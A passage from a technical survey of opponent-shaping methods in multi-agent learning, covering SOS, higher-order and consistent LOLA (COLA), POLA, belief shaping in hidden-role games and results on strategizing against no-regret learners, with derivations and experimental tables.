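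Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to that point and the learning rate is small enough. With a small learning rate, any point SOS converges to is a fixed point of the game. From a random start, it almost never converges to a *strict saddle*, a fixed point that is unstable in at least one direction.

The convergence proof requires the game's matrix of second derivatives to be invertible at the fixed point. This fails in the Tandem game because the fixed points form a line, so the evidence there is experimental. Over 300 runs, SOS reached average losses of 0, while LOLA averaged 4/9. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA. In another test, one neural network was trained to generate data that a second network could not tell from real samples. LOLA often drifted away from the correct solution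 after 8,000 to 10,000 updates, whereas SOS stayed close to it.

SOS controls the consequences of the false prediction but doesn't correct it, because each agent still models the other as naive. The agents also use the same value of p, which they calculate from both players' gradients, so the guarantee applies when both run SOS.

Stability can also mean worse losses for both players. In Letcher's example where LOLA improves both losses, SOS can settle only at the equilibrium, where both losses are zero. Some stable fixed points are poor outcomes, so Letcher and colleagues chose a small threshold, b = 0.1, to keep SOS from settling at them in the prisoner's dilemma. The convergence theorem holds for any b between 0 and 1, but the quality of the outcome may depend on the value chosen.

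### Modelling an opponent that also shapes

A more direct response is to give each agent a better model of the other by raising the order of LOLA. However, two agents of the same order still model each other incorrectly, because each assumes the other is one order lower.

For the Tandem game, the resting points at each order follow from repeating the earlier calculation. These are the values at a look-ahead rate of 0.1, with losses for equal riders:

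| Order of LOLA | Resting value of x + y | Loss for each rider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.122 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.190 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.164 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 1.171 | 0.20 |

The values swing back and forth because an agent pushes less when it expects strong resistance and more when it expects weak resistance. They settle at a point better than first-order LOLA's but worse than naive learning's. In Letcher's thesis, second-order LOLA brought a similar improvement in a close relative of the Tandem game, reducing losses from about 3 to about 2.4, compared with 0 at the equilibrium.

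The same thesis describes a "soft" second-order agent, which predicts a LOLA step by the opponent but treats it as a constant. In the Tandem game, each soft agent predicts that the other will push too hard, so it eases off. At a learning rate of 0.1, the riders stop at x + y = 0.954 with losses of −0.04, slightly better for both than the equilibrium. Letcher proves that, under a condition on the mixed derivatives, any step soft second-order agents take away from a Nash equilibrium lowers both losses if the learning rate is small enough. The thesis leaves open whether such agents converge in general.

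In the prisoner's dilemma tests by Foerster and colleagues, second-order LOLA scored −1.46 against a naive learner, compared with −1.28 for first-order LOLA. This is unsurprising because second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is a first-order LOLA learner. Against an actual first-order LOLA learner, its model has the right form, but it still did no better than first-order LOLA, so knowing the opponent's learning rule was evidently not enough to improve one-step shaping.

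Willi and colleagues let the order grow without limit and, if the updates converge, call the result *infinite-order LOLA*. They prove that its two agents predict each other correctly if the derivatives of the updates also converge.

The updates don't always converge. At a look-ahead rate of 1 in the Tandem game, the order-n update for each rider is

2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y)

From x = y = 0, a naive rider takes a step of 2, a first-order LOLA rider a step of 6, and a tenth-order rider a step of 4,094. Each extra level of reasoning roughly doubles the step. In this game, the sequence of steps converges only for look-ahead rates below 0.375. Even then, calculating a high order directly takes a lot of computation, because each order needs a further derivative.

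### Competitive gradient descent leaves out the shaping

There seemed to be a shortcut. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, proposed an update for two-player games that considers both players' steps together. It approximates the game near the current parameters, adds a penalty for large steps, and moves both players to the Nash equilibrium of the approximate game. The steps satisfy

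Δθ₁ = −η(∇₁L₁ + (∇₁∇₂L₁) Δθ₂)

Δθ₂ = −η(∇₂L₂ + (∇₂∇₁L₂) Δθ₁)

Solving the two equations requires a matrix inverse, which can be written as an infinite series. The first partial sum gives naive learning. The second gives the step of a player who expects the other to be naive, and each further sum adds a level of reasoning about what the other player expects. Schäfer and Anandkumar wrote that this series would recover higher-order LOLA. If so, competitive gradient descent would equal infinite-order LOLA and would need only second derivatives.

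Willi and colleagues prove that, contrary to an earlier claim, the series expansion of competitive gradient descent gives higher-order LookAhead rather than higher-order LOLA. The second partial sum of the series is LookAhead. Each player responds to the other's predicted step, but the equations contain no derivative of that step with respect to the player's own parameters, so the shaping term is missing.

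In the Tandem game, competitive gradient descent gives each rider the step −2η(x + y − 1)/(1 + 2η). This step is zero when x + y = 1, so the riders stay at the fixed points, and they converge at any look-ahead rate. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the method led to mutual defection even at a high look-ahead rate.

### COLA learns a pair of matching updates

Consistent LOLA, or COLA, aims directly at the property that infinite-order LOLA would have. Willi and colleagues look for two update functions, f₁ and f₂, which take both players' current parameters and return each player's next step. The functions are *consistent* if they satisfy

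f₁ = −η∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −η∇₂ L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

for every setting of the parameters. The derivative ∇₁ includes the effect of θ₁ on f₂, which is the shaping effect. Each player therefore takes the best shaping step against the step the other really takes. The number η is both the look-ahead rate and the actual step size.

COLA represents each function by a neural network and trains the two together. The training loss measures how far the equations are from holding:

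C = ‖f₁ + η∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)‖ + ‖f₂ + η∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)‖

The procedure draws random pairs of policies from a chosen region, calculates this *consistency loss* and adjusts the networks' weights to reduce it. After training, the networks stay fixed and supply the updates while the two agents learn the game.

Second derivatives suffice because the networks replace the nested formulas of higher-order LOLA. Writing out the gradient in the first equation gives

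∇₁L₁ + (∇₁f₂)ᵀ ∇₂L₁

with the derivatives of L₁ taken at (θ₁, θ₂ + f₂). Only first derivatives of the game's loss and of the network appear. Adjusting the weights by gradient descent requires one further derivative. Second-order LOLA, by contrast, already needs third derivatives.

The experiments used small networks. For polynomial games such as Tandem, each network had one hidden layer of eight units and trained for 120,000 steps. For games with action probabilities, each had three hidden layers of sixteen units.

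### Consistency does not remove the overshoot

The Tandem game is simple enough to solve the consistency equations by hand. Write s for x + y, and suppose that both riders use the same straight-line update, f = as + c. If rider 1 adds one unit of force, rider 2 responds by changing force by a. The share of the push that remains is u = 1 + a. The first consistency equation becomes

as + c = −2η[u(us + c) − 1]

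This must hold for every s, so the coefficients of s must match on both sides. That gives a = −2ηu², or

2ηu² + u − 1 = 0

At η = 0.1, one solution is u = 0.854. Each rider then expects the other to offset 14.6% of any push, and correctly predicts how the other's update depends on the current parameters. The update is f = −0.146s + 0.171, which is zero at s = 1.171. If the riders are equal, each has a loss of 0.20, about half the 0.41 under exact LOLA, so consistency reduces the overshoot but does not remove it.

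The remaining overshoot comes from the other cause Letcher identified. Both riders move at once, but each chooses a force as if the other could see that choice and partly offset it within the same update. Each has a correct formula for the other's response but applies it one step too early.

How much consistency helps depends on the look-ahead rate. For equal riders, the consistent solution always leaves a loss of exactly 2η each:

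| Look-ahead rate | Loss with exact LOLA | Loss with the consistent solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 17.8 | 0.60 |
| 1 | diverges | 2.00 |

At a low rate, the naive model predicts the opponent's step almost correctly, so correcting the model changes little. At a high rate, the correction prevents very large losses, but the players still do worse than two naive learners, whose losses average 0.

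Willi and colleagues state as a proposition that consistent updates need not preserve stable fixed points. For the Tandem game, they give a pair of consistent updates at a rate of 1 that preserves none of these points. They also prove that no linear solution, at any rate, preserves more than one point on the line. They present the result as refuting an earlier suggestion that inconsistency caused LOLA's failure. The result fits Letcher's fuller account, in which the naive model was only one of two causes.

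### More than one answer can be consistent

The quadratic equation for u has a second solution, −5.854 at η = 0.1. At this solution, each rider expects a push of one unit to make the other pull back by 6.854 units, and the other's update does depend on the parameters as expected. Willi and colleagues use such pairs to prove that consistent updates are not unique, even among linear updates.

In this case the second solution would be useless for learning. It has a resting point at x + y = −0.171, but every joint update multiplies the distance from that point by −12.7, so the riders swing further away each time unless they start exactly on it. Consistency alone doesn't exclude this pair, because the equations require beliefs to match updates but don't require the updates to converge.

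In practice, COLA seems to find similar solutions each time it is trained. Over five training runs in the Tandem game and matching pennies, the learned updates pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.00 (1 means an identical direction). In the Tandem game, COLA also reached a similar outcome to eighth-order LOLA, which suggests that training found the useful solution.

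### Convergence at high look-ahead rates

Consistency has its clearest theoretical benefit in the earlier zero-sum game, here with losses of xy and −xy. Willi and colleagues prove that when the rate is above 1, LOLA and SOS diverge from every starting point except the equilibrium. The only linear consistent solution converges at every positive rate, and does so faster as the rate rises.

Its update for the first player is

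f₁ = −η(y + 2ηx)/(1 + 2η²)

and the second player's has the same form. The denominator grows with the look-ahead rate and restrains the step. The table shows how one joint update changes the players' distance from the equilibrium, with values below 1 meaning that they move closer.

| Rate | Naive learning | LOLA, Taylor form with all terms | Consistent solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
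| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 7.28 | 0.25 |

At a look-ahead rate of 0.5, LOLA converges slightly faster than the consistent solution, so the consistent solution's advantage is that it tolerates higher rates. This matters because a one-step method sometimes needs a high look-ahead rate to give shaping enough weight.

### What COLA achieved in the experiments

Willi and colleagues measured consistency at several look-ahead rates and then trained pairs of agents with each method. The next table gives selected consistency losses, where zero means full consistency. The higher-order column shows sixth-order LOLA for the Tandem game and fourth-order LOLA for the other games.

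| Game | Look-ahead rate | Higher-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Tandem | 1 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Matching pennies | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Matching pennies | 10 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 381 | 1.06 |

Raising the order of LOLA makes its updates more consistent, often more so than COLA's, as long as the rate is below a threshold that differs by game. Above that threshold, raising the order eventually makes the updates less consistent, and COLA has a large advantage. COLA is weakest in the prisoner's dilemma, where its networks handle ten parameters instead of two. In that game, even ordinary LOLA was more consistent at a rate of 0.03, with a consistency loss of 0.002 against COLA's 0.16.

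In the prisoner's dilemma, the strength of the look-ahead seems to have mattered more for cooperation than consistency, meaning whether the agents predicted each other correctly. At a look-ahead rate of 0.03, all the methods learned to defect, although higher-order LOLA was almost perfectly consistent. At a rate of 1, COLA came close to the best total payoff, but exact LOLA, Taylor LOLA and SOS found tit-for-tat with inconsistent models.

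The COLA paper is also unclear about which strategy its agents learned. According to its introduction, COLA does not find tit-for-tat, but the results section describes a strategy "qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat", though noisier. The payoff is reported as nearly optimal in both sections.

COLA had a clearer advantage in the other games. In matching pennies at a rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged, and did so faster than it did at low rates. More consistent updates also tended to give steadier learning there.

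In a one-round Ultimatum game, a proposer could offer to split $10 evenly or keep $8, and the responder could reject the uneven offer, leaving both with nothing. At low look-ahead rates, every method learned the uneven split. At a high rate, only COLA consistently reached the even split. Rejecting the uneven offer costs the responder $2 immediately and pays off only if the proposer learns to offer $5, so this result also depends on giving future learning enough weight.

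In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and if neither swerves, both lose 100 points. At high look-ahead rates, Taylor LOLA and SOS learned to crash, while COLA, higher-order LOLA, competitive gradient descent and exact LOLA learned to swerve. Exact LOLA swerved despite being inconsistent, so the crashes are more likely due to the Taylor approximation than to inconsistency. SOS builds on that approximation, and its theoretical guarantees cover only small look-ahead rates.

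### What COLA still requires

Training COLA requires both players' loss functions and their exact gradients at parameter settings drawn from across a region. The experiments used games where a formula gives these values. Estimating them from sampled play would bring back the noise of LOLA's second derivatives at every setting used in training.

Large policies are also an obstacle for COLA, as they are for Meta-Value Learning, because a COLA network takes both players' complete parameters as input and must return a full update. Willi and colleagues left larger games and games with more than two players to future work.

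COLA also keeps the one-step objective, so consistent agents can be just as short-sighted as LOLA agents. Consistency depends on both agents, so COLA mispredicts a naive learner, which first-order LOLA models correctly. Two COLA agents would also mispredict each other if they trained their networks separately and found different solutions, though the similarity between training runs suggests this may be rare in small games.

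### When do consistent beliefs exist?

Willi and colleagues left open whether the consistency equations have a solution in every game. Economists had studied a related question for decades using *conjectures*, a player's beliefs about how the other player's action depends on its own. Conjectures are consistent if each player's best response matches the other player's conjecture about it.

Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023) analyse this idea in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* for two-player games with quadratic costs and straight-line conjectures. They derive equations that consistent conjectures must satisfy and show that these may have no solution even in these games. When each player chooses a single number, the process of repeatedly updating the conjectures to match the other player's response has two fixed points, typically one stable and one unstable. They also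 give conditions for a unique stable equilibrium in larger games.

The two Tandem solutions show the same pattern. For rates below 0.375, repeatedly raising the order of LOLA leads to u = 0.854 or its equivalent and away from the negative solution. The comparison is limited because conjectures are about the actions players choose, while COLA's functions are about learning steps.

The Tandem game violates an assumption that Calderone and colleagues make about the payoff matrices. Direct calculation shows that, with consistent conjectures about actions, each rider would expect the other to cancel every push completely. Pedalling harder would then always seem better, so no amount of force would be best. COLA avoids this problem because it assumes a single limited step. But as the look-ahead rate rises, its useful solution approaches complete cancellation, which is why the losses of 2η grow without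 limit.

Consistent beliefs may also be hard to represent. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that some markets with two competing firms may have no consistent polynomial conjectures. A neural network can represent many other functions, but such cases are a reason to check the remaining consistency loss rather than assume that training has found a solution.

Consistent conjectures can still help describe real learners. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) uses them to study repeated play between a person and a machine that adapt to each other. Calderone and colleagues report that the resulting equilibria describe this adaptation well.

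### Changing the losses instead of the predictions

Even with perfectly matched predictions, the Tandem riders do worse than naive learners, because each rider still cares only about its own loss. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) changes that objective. Agent 1 minimises L₁ + c₁L₂ and agent 2 minimises L₂ + c₂L₁, where the preference weights c₁ and c₂ measure how much each agent cares about the other's loss. The agents update their policies with SOS.

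With both weights equal to 1 in the Tandem game, the riders share the objective 2(x + y)² − 2(x + y). They settle at x + y = 0.5, and when x = y each has a loss of −0.25, the best they can achieve together. SOS reached a different fixed point because the game had changed, not because it had become better at shaping.

Caring about the other player is risky if only one agent does it. Suppose rider 1 uses a weight of 1, rider 2 uses a weight of 0, and both take naive steps. When the total force x + y is between 0.5 and 1, rider 1 keeps reducing its force to lower the total while rider 2 keeps increasing its force to raise it, so rider 1's loss grows without limit.

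Qiao and colleagues therefore let the agents learn their weights. Each agent estimates from recent updates how much the opponent's weight changes when its own changes, then uses this to decide whether raising its own weight would reduce its loss. If the weights reach c₁c₂ = 1, the two objectives become proportional, so the agents no longer have conflicting aims. The method still requires white-box access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

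## What if the opponent's parameters, payoffs or learning rule are unknown?

To differentiate through an opponent's update, a shaping agent has to calculate that update. For this it needs the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, and an error in each has a different effect.

| What the agent must know | Where it enters LOLA's update | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's parameters | The agent takes every derivative at θ₂ | The agent shapes a policy that the opponent does not have |
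| The opponent's payoffs | The mixed derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ | The shaping term can point the wrong way |
| The learning rule | The form of the assumed step Δθ₂ | The opponent responds differently, or not at all |
| The step size | The look-ahead rate η | The shaping term is too large or too small |
| Batch and timing | One update, based on play against the agent's current policy | The agent's influence arrives later or in smaller portions |

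An error in the payoffs can make shaping worse than no shaping. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y, and each receives the product xy. Player 2 is a naive learner, but player 1 believes that player 2 receives −xy. Player 1 therefore expects a larger x to make player 2 lower y, so it holds x back. With a look-ahead rate of 1 and real steps of 0.1, both numbers eventually grow by about 6% per update. They would grow by 10% if player 1 did not shape, and by 16% if it knew the true payoffs.

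Foerster and colleagues assume that the agents update their policies only between batches of episodes. Many learners also reuse experience from earlier batches. If an opponent trains equally on its last 100 batches, agent 1's current policy supplies only 1% of the data for the next update, so LOLA overestimates its immediate influence roughly a hundredfold. The current batch also affects the 99 updates after that, which a one-step look-ahead leaves out.

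Some opponents have no usable derivative. A person is one example, because no known formula describes how a particular person will revise a strategy. A search procedure that tries many policies and keeps the best one follows a rule, but its choice changes in jumps. Suppose such an opponent helps agent 1 only when agent 1 offers an incentive above 0.4. At an incentive of 0.3, the derivative of its response is zero, so the shaping term is also zero, even though an incentive slightly above 0.4 would get its help.

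### Inferring the opponent's policy from its moves

Foerster and colleagues relaxed one of these requirements, access to the opponent's parameters. Their agent watches the opponent's actions and looks for the parameters that make those actions most probable:

θ̂₂ = argmax Σₜ log π₂(uₜ | sₜ; θ₂)

Here uₜ is the opponent's action in situation sₜ. The agent uses this *maximum-likelihood* estimate in place of θ₂ in the LOLA update. Because the opponent keeps learning, the agent repeatedly adjusts the estimate to fit the most recent play.

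When the opponent's policy is a table of probabilities, agent 1 can estimate each probability as the observed frequency. If the opponent cooperated in 30 of the 40 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, the estimate for that situation is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.07. Probabilities for rare situations are harder to estimate. Once both players mostly defect, agent 1 sees few replies to cooperation, although shaping depends on how those replies might change.

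In the Coin Game, LOLA agents with access to each other's true parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for LOLA agents that modelled those parameters. Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately, which corresponds to 50%, so modelling removed about two thirds of LOLA's improvement over naive learning.

The exact figures of 80% and 60% are doubtful. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that bugs in the original game code, including one that resolved every tie in favour of the red agent, make the original results irreproducible. The gap between the two figures is probably more reliable than either figure, if both conditions used the same code.

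Foerster and colleagues attribute the gap to redundancy in neural networks. Many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. They note, for example, that an agent could reorder the weights of a layer without changing what it does. An agent therefore cannot infer its opponent's true weights from observed moves, and its estimate adds both noise and bias to the update.

Reordering the opponent's parameters doesn't change LOLA's shaping term, because the term is a sum over all of them, but rescaling them can. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the behaviour unchanged. However, it halves the derivatives for the incoming weights and doubles those for the outgoing ones. Each contribution to the shaping term is a product of two such derivatives, so the contributions from the incoming weights shrink to a quarter and those from the outgoing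 weights grow fourfold.

### Identical behaviour, different updates

Zhao and colleagues identified this dependence on *parameterisation*, the way numbers encode a policy, as a general fault in LOLA. It affects both agents that know the opponent's parameters and agents that have to guess them.

LOLA's prediction can depend on how the opponent's policy is parameterized, even when the policy has only one parameter. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability 0.5, and its return rises by 1 for each unit increase in that probability. If its parameter is the log odds of cooperating, the gradient is 0.25, and a step with a look-ahead rate of 1 raises the probability to 0.562. Now let the parameter be a tenth of the log odds. The opponent behaves as before, but the gradient is 2.5 and the same look-ahead rate takes the log odds to 25, so LOLA predicts near-certain cooperation.

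With one parameter, a different look-ahead rate would correct the prediction, but with several, the direction of the update can also change. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the iterated prisoner's dilemma using a change of basis. An ordinary policy has five log odds, one for each situation. After the change, the parameter for "I cooperated and the other player defected" still sets the log odds for that situation, but the agent also subtracts twice its value from the log odds in each of the other four. The transformation is invertible, so the agent can still represent every policy.

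Gradient steps behave very differently in the new coordinates. Suppose the gradient with respect to the ordinary log odds is −1 in all five situations, which pushes the agent equally towards defection in each. After the transformation, a step of size 1 changes the log odds by −15 in four situations and by +7 in the situation where the other player has just exploited the agent. This example leaves out the shaping term, but the LOLA agents in the experiment ended up with this kind of policy. They defected almost everywhere and cooperated only after being exploited, nearly the opposite of tit-for-tat.

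### Measuring steps by behaviour

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, starts from another way of writing a gradient step. To reduce a loss L from the current parameters θ, an agent can minimise a straight-line approximation of L plus a penalty for moving:

L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀ(θ″ − θ) + ‖θ″ − θ‖² / 2λ

Here θ″ is a candidate for the new parameters. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ″ = θ − λ∇L(θ), an ordinary gradient step of size λ. Distance in a gradient step is therefore the change in parameters, which need not match the change in behaviour.

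POLA penalises changes in behaviour instead, and it applies this principle to both players. For any candidate policy θ₁″, agent 1 works out where the opponent would go:

θ₂′(θ₁″) = argmin over θ₂″ of L₂(θ₁″, θ₂″) + β_in D(π₂, π₂″)

It then chooses its own new parameters in the light of that response:

θ₁′ = argmin over θ₁″ of L₁(θ₁″, θ₂′(θ₁″)) + β_out D(π₁, π₁″)

D measures how much two policies differ. In practice, Zhao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and average it over situations. A larger weight β keeps the new policy closer to the old one, as a smaller step size would.

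Every quantity in these two problems depends on the players' parameters only through how the players behave. If two parameter settings give the same policies, the problems have the same solutions in terms of behaviour, provided each solution is unique. In the one-parameter example, a penalty weight of 4 moves the probability of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.562 under either parameterisation. LOLA is the special case that replaces both losses with linear approximations and both penalties with squared parameter distance.

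The nested problems usually can't be solved exactly, so Zhao and colleagues built two approximations. *Outer POLA* keeps LOLA's ordinary gradient step for the opponent and solves only agent 1's problem, taking gradient steps until the policy stops changing. It needs exact losses and is still sensitive to how the opponent's policy is encoded.

*POLA-DiCE* runs an inner loop of gradient steps on the opponent's penalised loss and an outer loop on agent 1's. It uses DiCE to estimate the derivatives for each step from a fresh batch of simulated episodes. With one outer step and no penalties, it reduces to LOLA-DiCE.

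### Results with neural networks and modelled opponents

The table shows the probability of cooperation, averaged over 20 runs, that pairs of agents learned in the one-memory prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are equivalent to those in the original LOLA experiments. Tit-for-tat's probabilities would be 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

| Method and policy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the other cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
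|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, changed basis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA, table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA, changed basis | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Outer POLA recovers reciprocity in both settings where LOLA loses it, but its neural-network agents still cooperate 45% of the time after being exploited. Against a partner with exactly these agents' average cooperation probabilities, a player who defects once gains 1 point immediately and loses about 1.04 discounted points in the next round, so defection is only weakly deterred.

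How well LOLA works with neural networks also depends on the payoffs. When Zhao and colleagues made cooperation more rewarding, LOLA's networks learned to answer cooperation with cooperation at least 97% of the time, but the networks almost always defected when cooperation was less rewarding.

A separate experiment varied only the model of the opponent. The agents used tabular policies and fitted the model as if they had unlimited data. The columns average over situations in which the other player had just cooperated or defected.

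| Method and opponent model | First round | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| LOLA, changed basis | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| POLA, table | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| POLA, changed basis | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

LOLA worked well when it modelled the opponent as a neural network, although it had failed when its own policy was a network. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the opponent's assumed step, which is usually a move towards defection in every situation, is less sensitive to parameterisation than the agent's own second-order update. If so, noise in the fitted opponent model may explain more of LOLA's poor result in the Coin Game than redundant weights do.

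Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents recurrent networks that remember the whole history of play. POLA-DiCE agents almost always cooperated with each other, while LOLA-DiCE agents often learned to defect. In the Coin Game, POLA-DiCE agents scored close to the cooperative maximum, but LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to take every coin. Against a scripted player that always defected, POLA-DiCE agents defected too. Opponent modelling made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma and slightly weakened reciprocity in the Coin Game.

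These results took a lot of data. One complete POLA-DiCE update used 1.2 million simulated episodes (200 outer steps, each with three batches of 2,000), while a LOLA-DiCE update used 4,000. Zhao and colleagues instead compare the methods per outer step, because each outer step changes the agent's policy. By that measure, POLA-DiCE needs only 1.5 times as many episodes as LOLA-DiCE. With opponent modelling, the agents also played 400,000 real episodes between updates to fit the models, and few opponents outside a laboratory would keep their policy fixed for that long.

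POLA does not depend on how the opponent's policy is encoded, and with opponent modelling it works without access to the opponent's parameters. It still assumes that the opponent improves its own return in small steps against agent 1's policy. It also requires a simulator to play the trial episodes and the opponent's rewards, which the modelling version also uses to estimate the value of situations for the opponent. In the experiments, the agents had full knowledge of the environment's rules.

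### Shaping beliefs instead of parameters

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, published in May 2026, avoids using the opponent's parameters by shaping beliefs instead. It applies to games in which players have hidden roles, such as spy or ally, and try to work out each other's roles. The shaping agent estimates what each observer believes about its role and differentiates through changes in that belief.

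The assumed update is Bayes' rule. If b(z) is the observer's probability for role z, then after seeing action a,

new b(z) ∝ π(a | o, z) b(z)

where π(a | o, z) is the chance that a player in role z would take that action given observation o. Suppose an observer starts at 50% for "spy" and sees an action that spies take 20% of the time and allies 60% of the time. The belief in "spy" falls to 25%. If the agent changes its policy so that spies take the action 40% of the time, the same action lowers the belief only to 40%. The calculation assumes that the observer knows how each role plays, including after the agent has changed its policy.

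During training, a critic network learns to predict the agent's return from the agent's situation and the observers' beliefs. The agent simulates k belief updates, computes the derivative of the predicted return with respect to the final beliefs, and backpropagates it through the updates to its own policy. It adds the resulting gradient to the update of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. No term rewards deception directly, so the agent can learn either to hide its role or to reveal it.

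This replaces one assumed update rule with another. The agent no longer needs the opponent's payoffs, weights or step size, but it needs a fixed list of possible roles, an observer who updates beliefs roughly by Bayes' rule, and an estimate of what that observer sees. Its influence is also narrower than what LOLA aims for, because within an episode it influences the observer's beliefs about a role that stays fixed, whereas LOLA tries to influence how the opponent's whole policy changes from one episode to the next.

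The paper tests the method in three games. In Rescue-the-General, a red agent tries to kill a general before a blue team can rescue him. In Avalon, two spies try to sabotage missions that three other players vote on. In a four-player version of the Coin Game, one player has a hidden selfish or altruistic role. The baselines are PPO alone and Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), an older method that rewards the agent at every step for misleading observers. Figures after ± are standard errors.

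| Method | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Avalon, win rate | Coin Game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| BBM | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.24 ± 0.10 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| Belief shaping, k = 1 | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.36 ± 0.11 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| Belief shaping, k = 3 | 0.21 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.09 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| Belief shaping, k = 5 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.04 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
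| Separate estimate per observer, k = 1 | – | 0.56 ± 0.05 | – |
| Separate estimate per observer, k = 3 | – | 0.51 ± 0.01 | – |

The only clear improvement over PPO is in Avalon, when the agent estimates separately what each observer sees. There, a spy has to mislead some players while coordinating with another. Most of the other gains are smaller than their standard errors. The paper's bound on the error in the simulated beliefs grows in proportion to k, which is consistent with the fall at k = 5 in Rescue-the-General.

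The experiments leave out LOLA and other methods that shape parameters, on the grounds that they would need too much computation in these games, so they do not show that shaping beliefs works better than shaping parameters. The opponents also trained alongside the shaping agent, and nobody has yet tested whether the learned strategies work against unfamiliar players, who may draw different conclusions from the same actions.

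### What is knowing a learning rule worth?

Theorists have separately studied how much a player could gain from knowing how its opponent learns. They usually model the opponent as a *no-regret learner*, whose average regret per round shrinks to zero over time. Regret is the difference between what the learner earned and what playing the best single action every round would have earned against the same moves by the other player. The other player, called the optimizer, can plan its moves freely.

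The benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most that the optimizer could get by announcing a fixed mix of actions and letting the learner choose its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that under mild conditions the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner. It plays the Stackelberg mix, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then gives the learner a lower expected payoff, so the share of rounds in which it chooses one must shrink toward zero. The optimizer must know the learner's payoffs but not its learning rule.

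In the prisoner's dilemma, this suggests that a player can bring about cooperation with less information than LOLA assumes. Here each "round" of the theory is a whole episode, and each "action" is a complete strategy. If the player keeps to tit-for-tat, the learner's best response is to cooperate, so any no-regret learner with a cooperative strategy available will eventually cooperate almost all the time. Knowing the learning rule matters if the player wants to earn more than the payoff from mutual cooperation, or to earn that payoff sooner.

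How much more depends on the game and the learner. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the optimizer chooses a row and the learner a column, with the optimizer's payoff first and s a very small positive number:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, s | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer wants to play Bottom against Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. The optimizer can do better if the learner is *mean-based*, meaning it nearly always plays whichever action has the best total so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. The optimizer then switches to Bottom for the second half. Left soon loses its small lead, and Middle is so far behind that it catches up only at the end. The learner therefore plays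 Right for almost the whole second half, and the optimizer averages 1 point per round over the whole game.

Many common algorithms are mean-based. Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner with a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, the optimizer cannot get more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. The same limit applies when the learner has only two actions, or when the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

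In zero-sum games, the optimizer can still gain, but its average gain per round approaches zero. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, study a large class of no-regret learners whose steps shrink in proportion to 1/√t. An optimizer that knows the learning rule can collect a total surplus that grows at least like √T over T rounds. A surplus of exactly √T would average 0.01 points per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million. Random errors in the learner's record of payoffs do not remove this surplus, provided the optimizer can profit from the learner's long-run average response.

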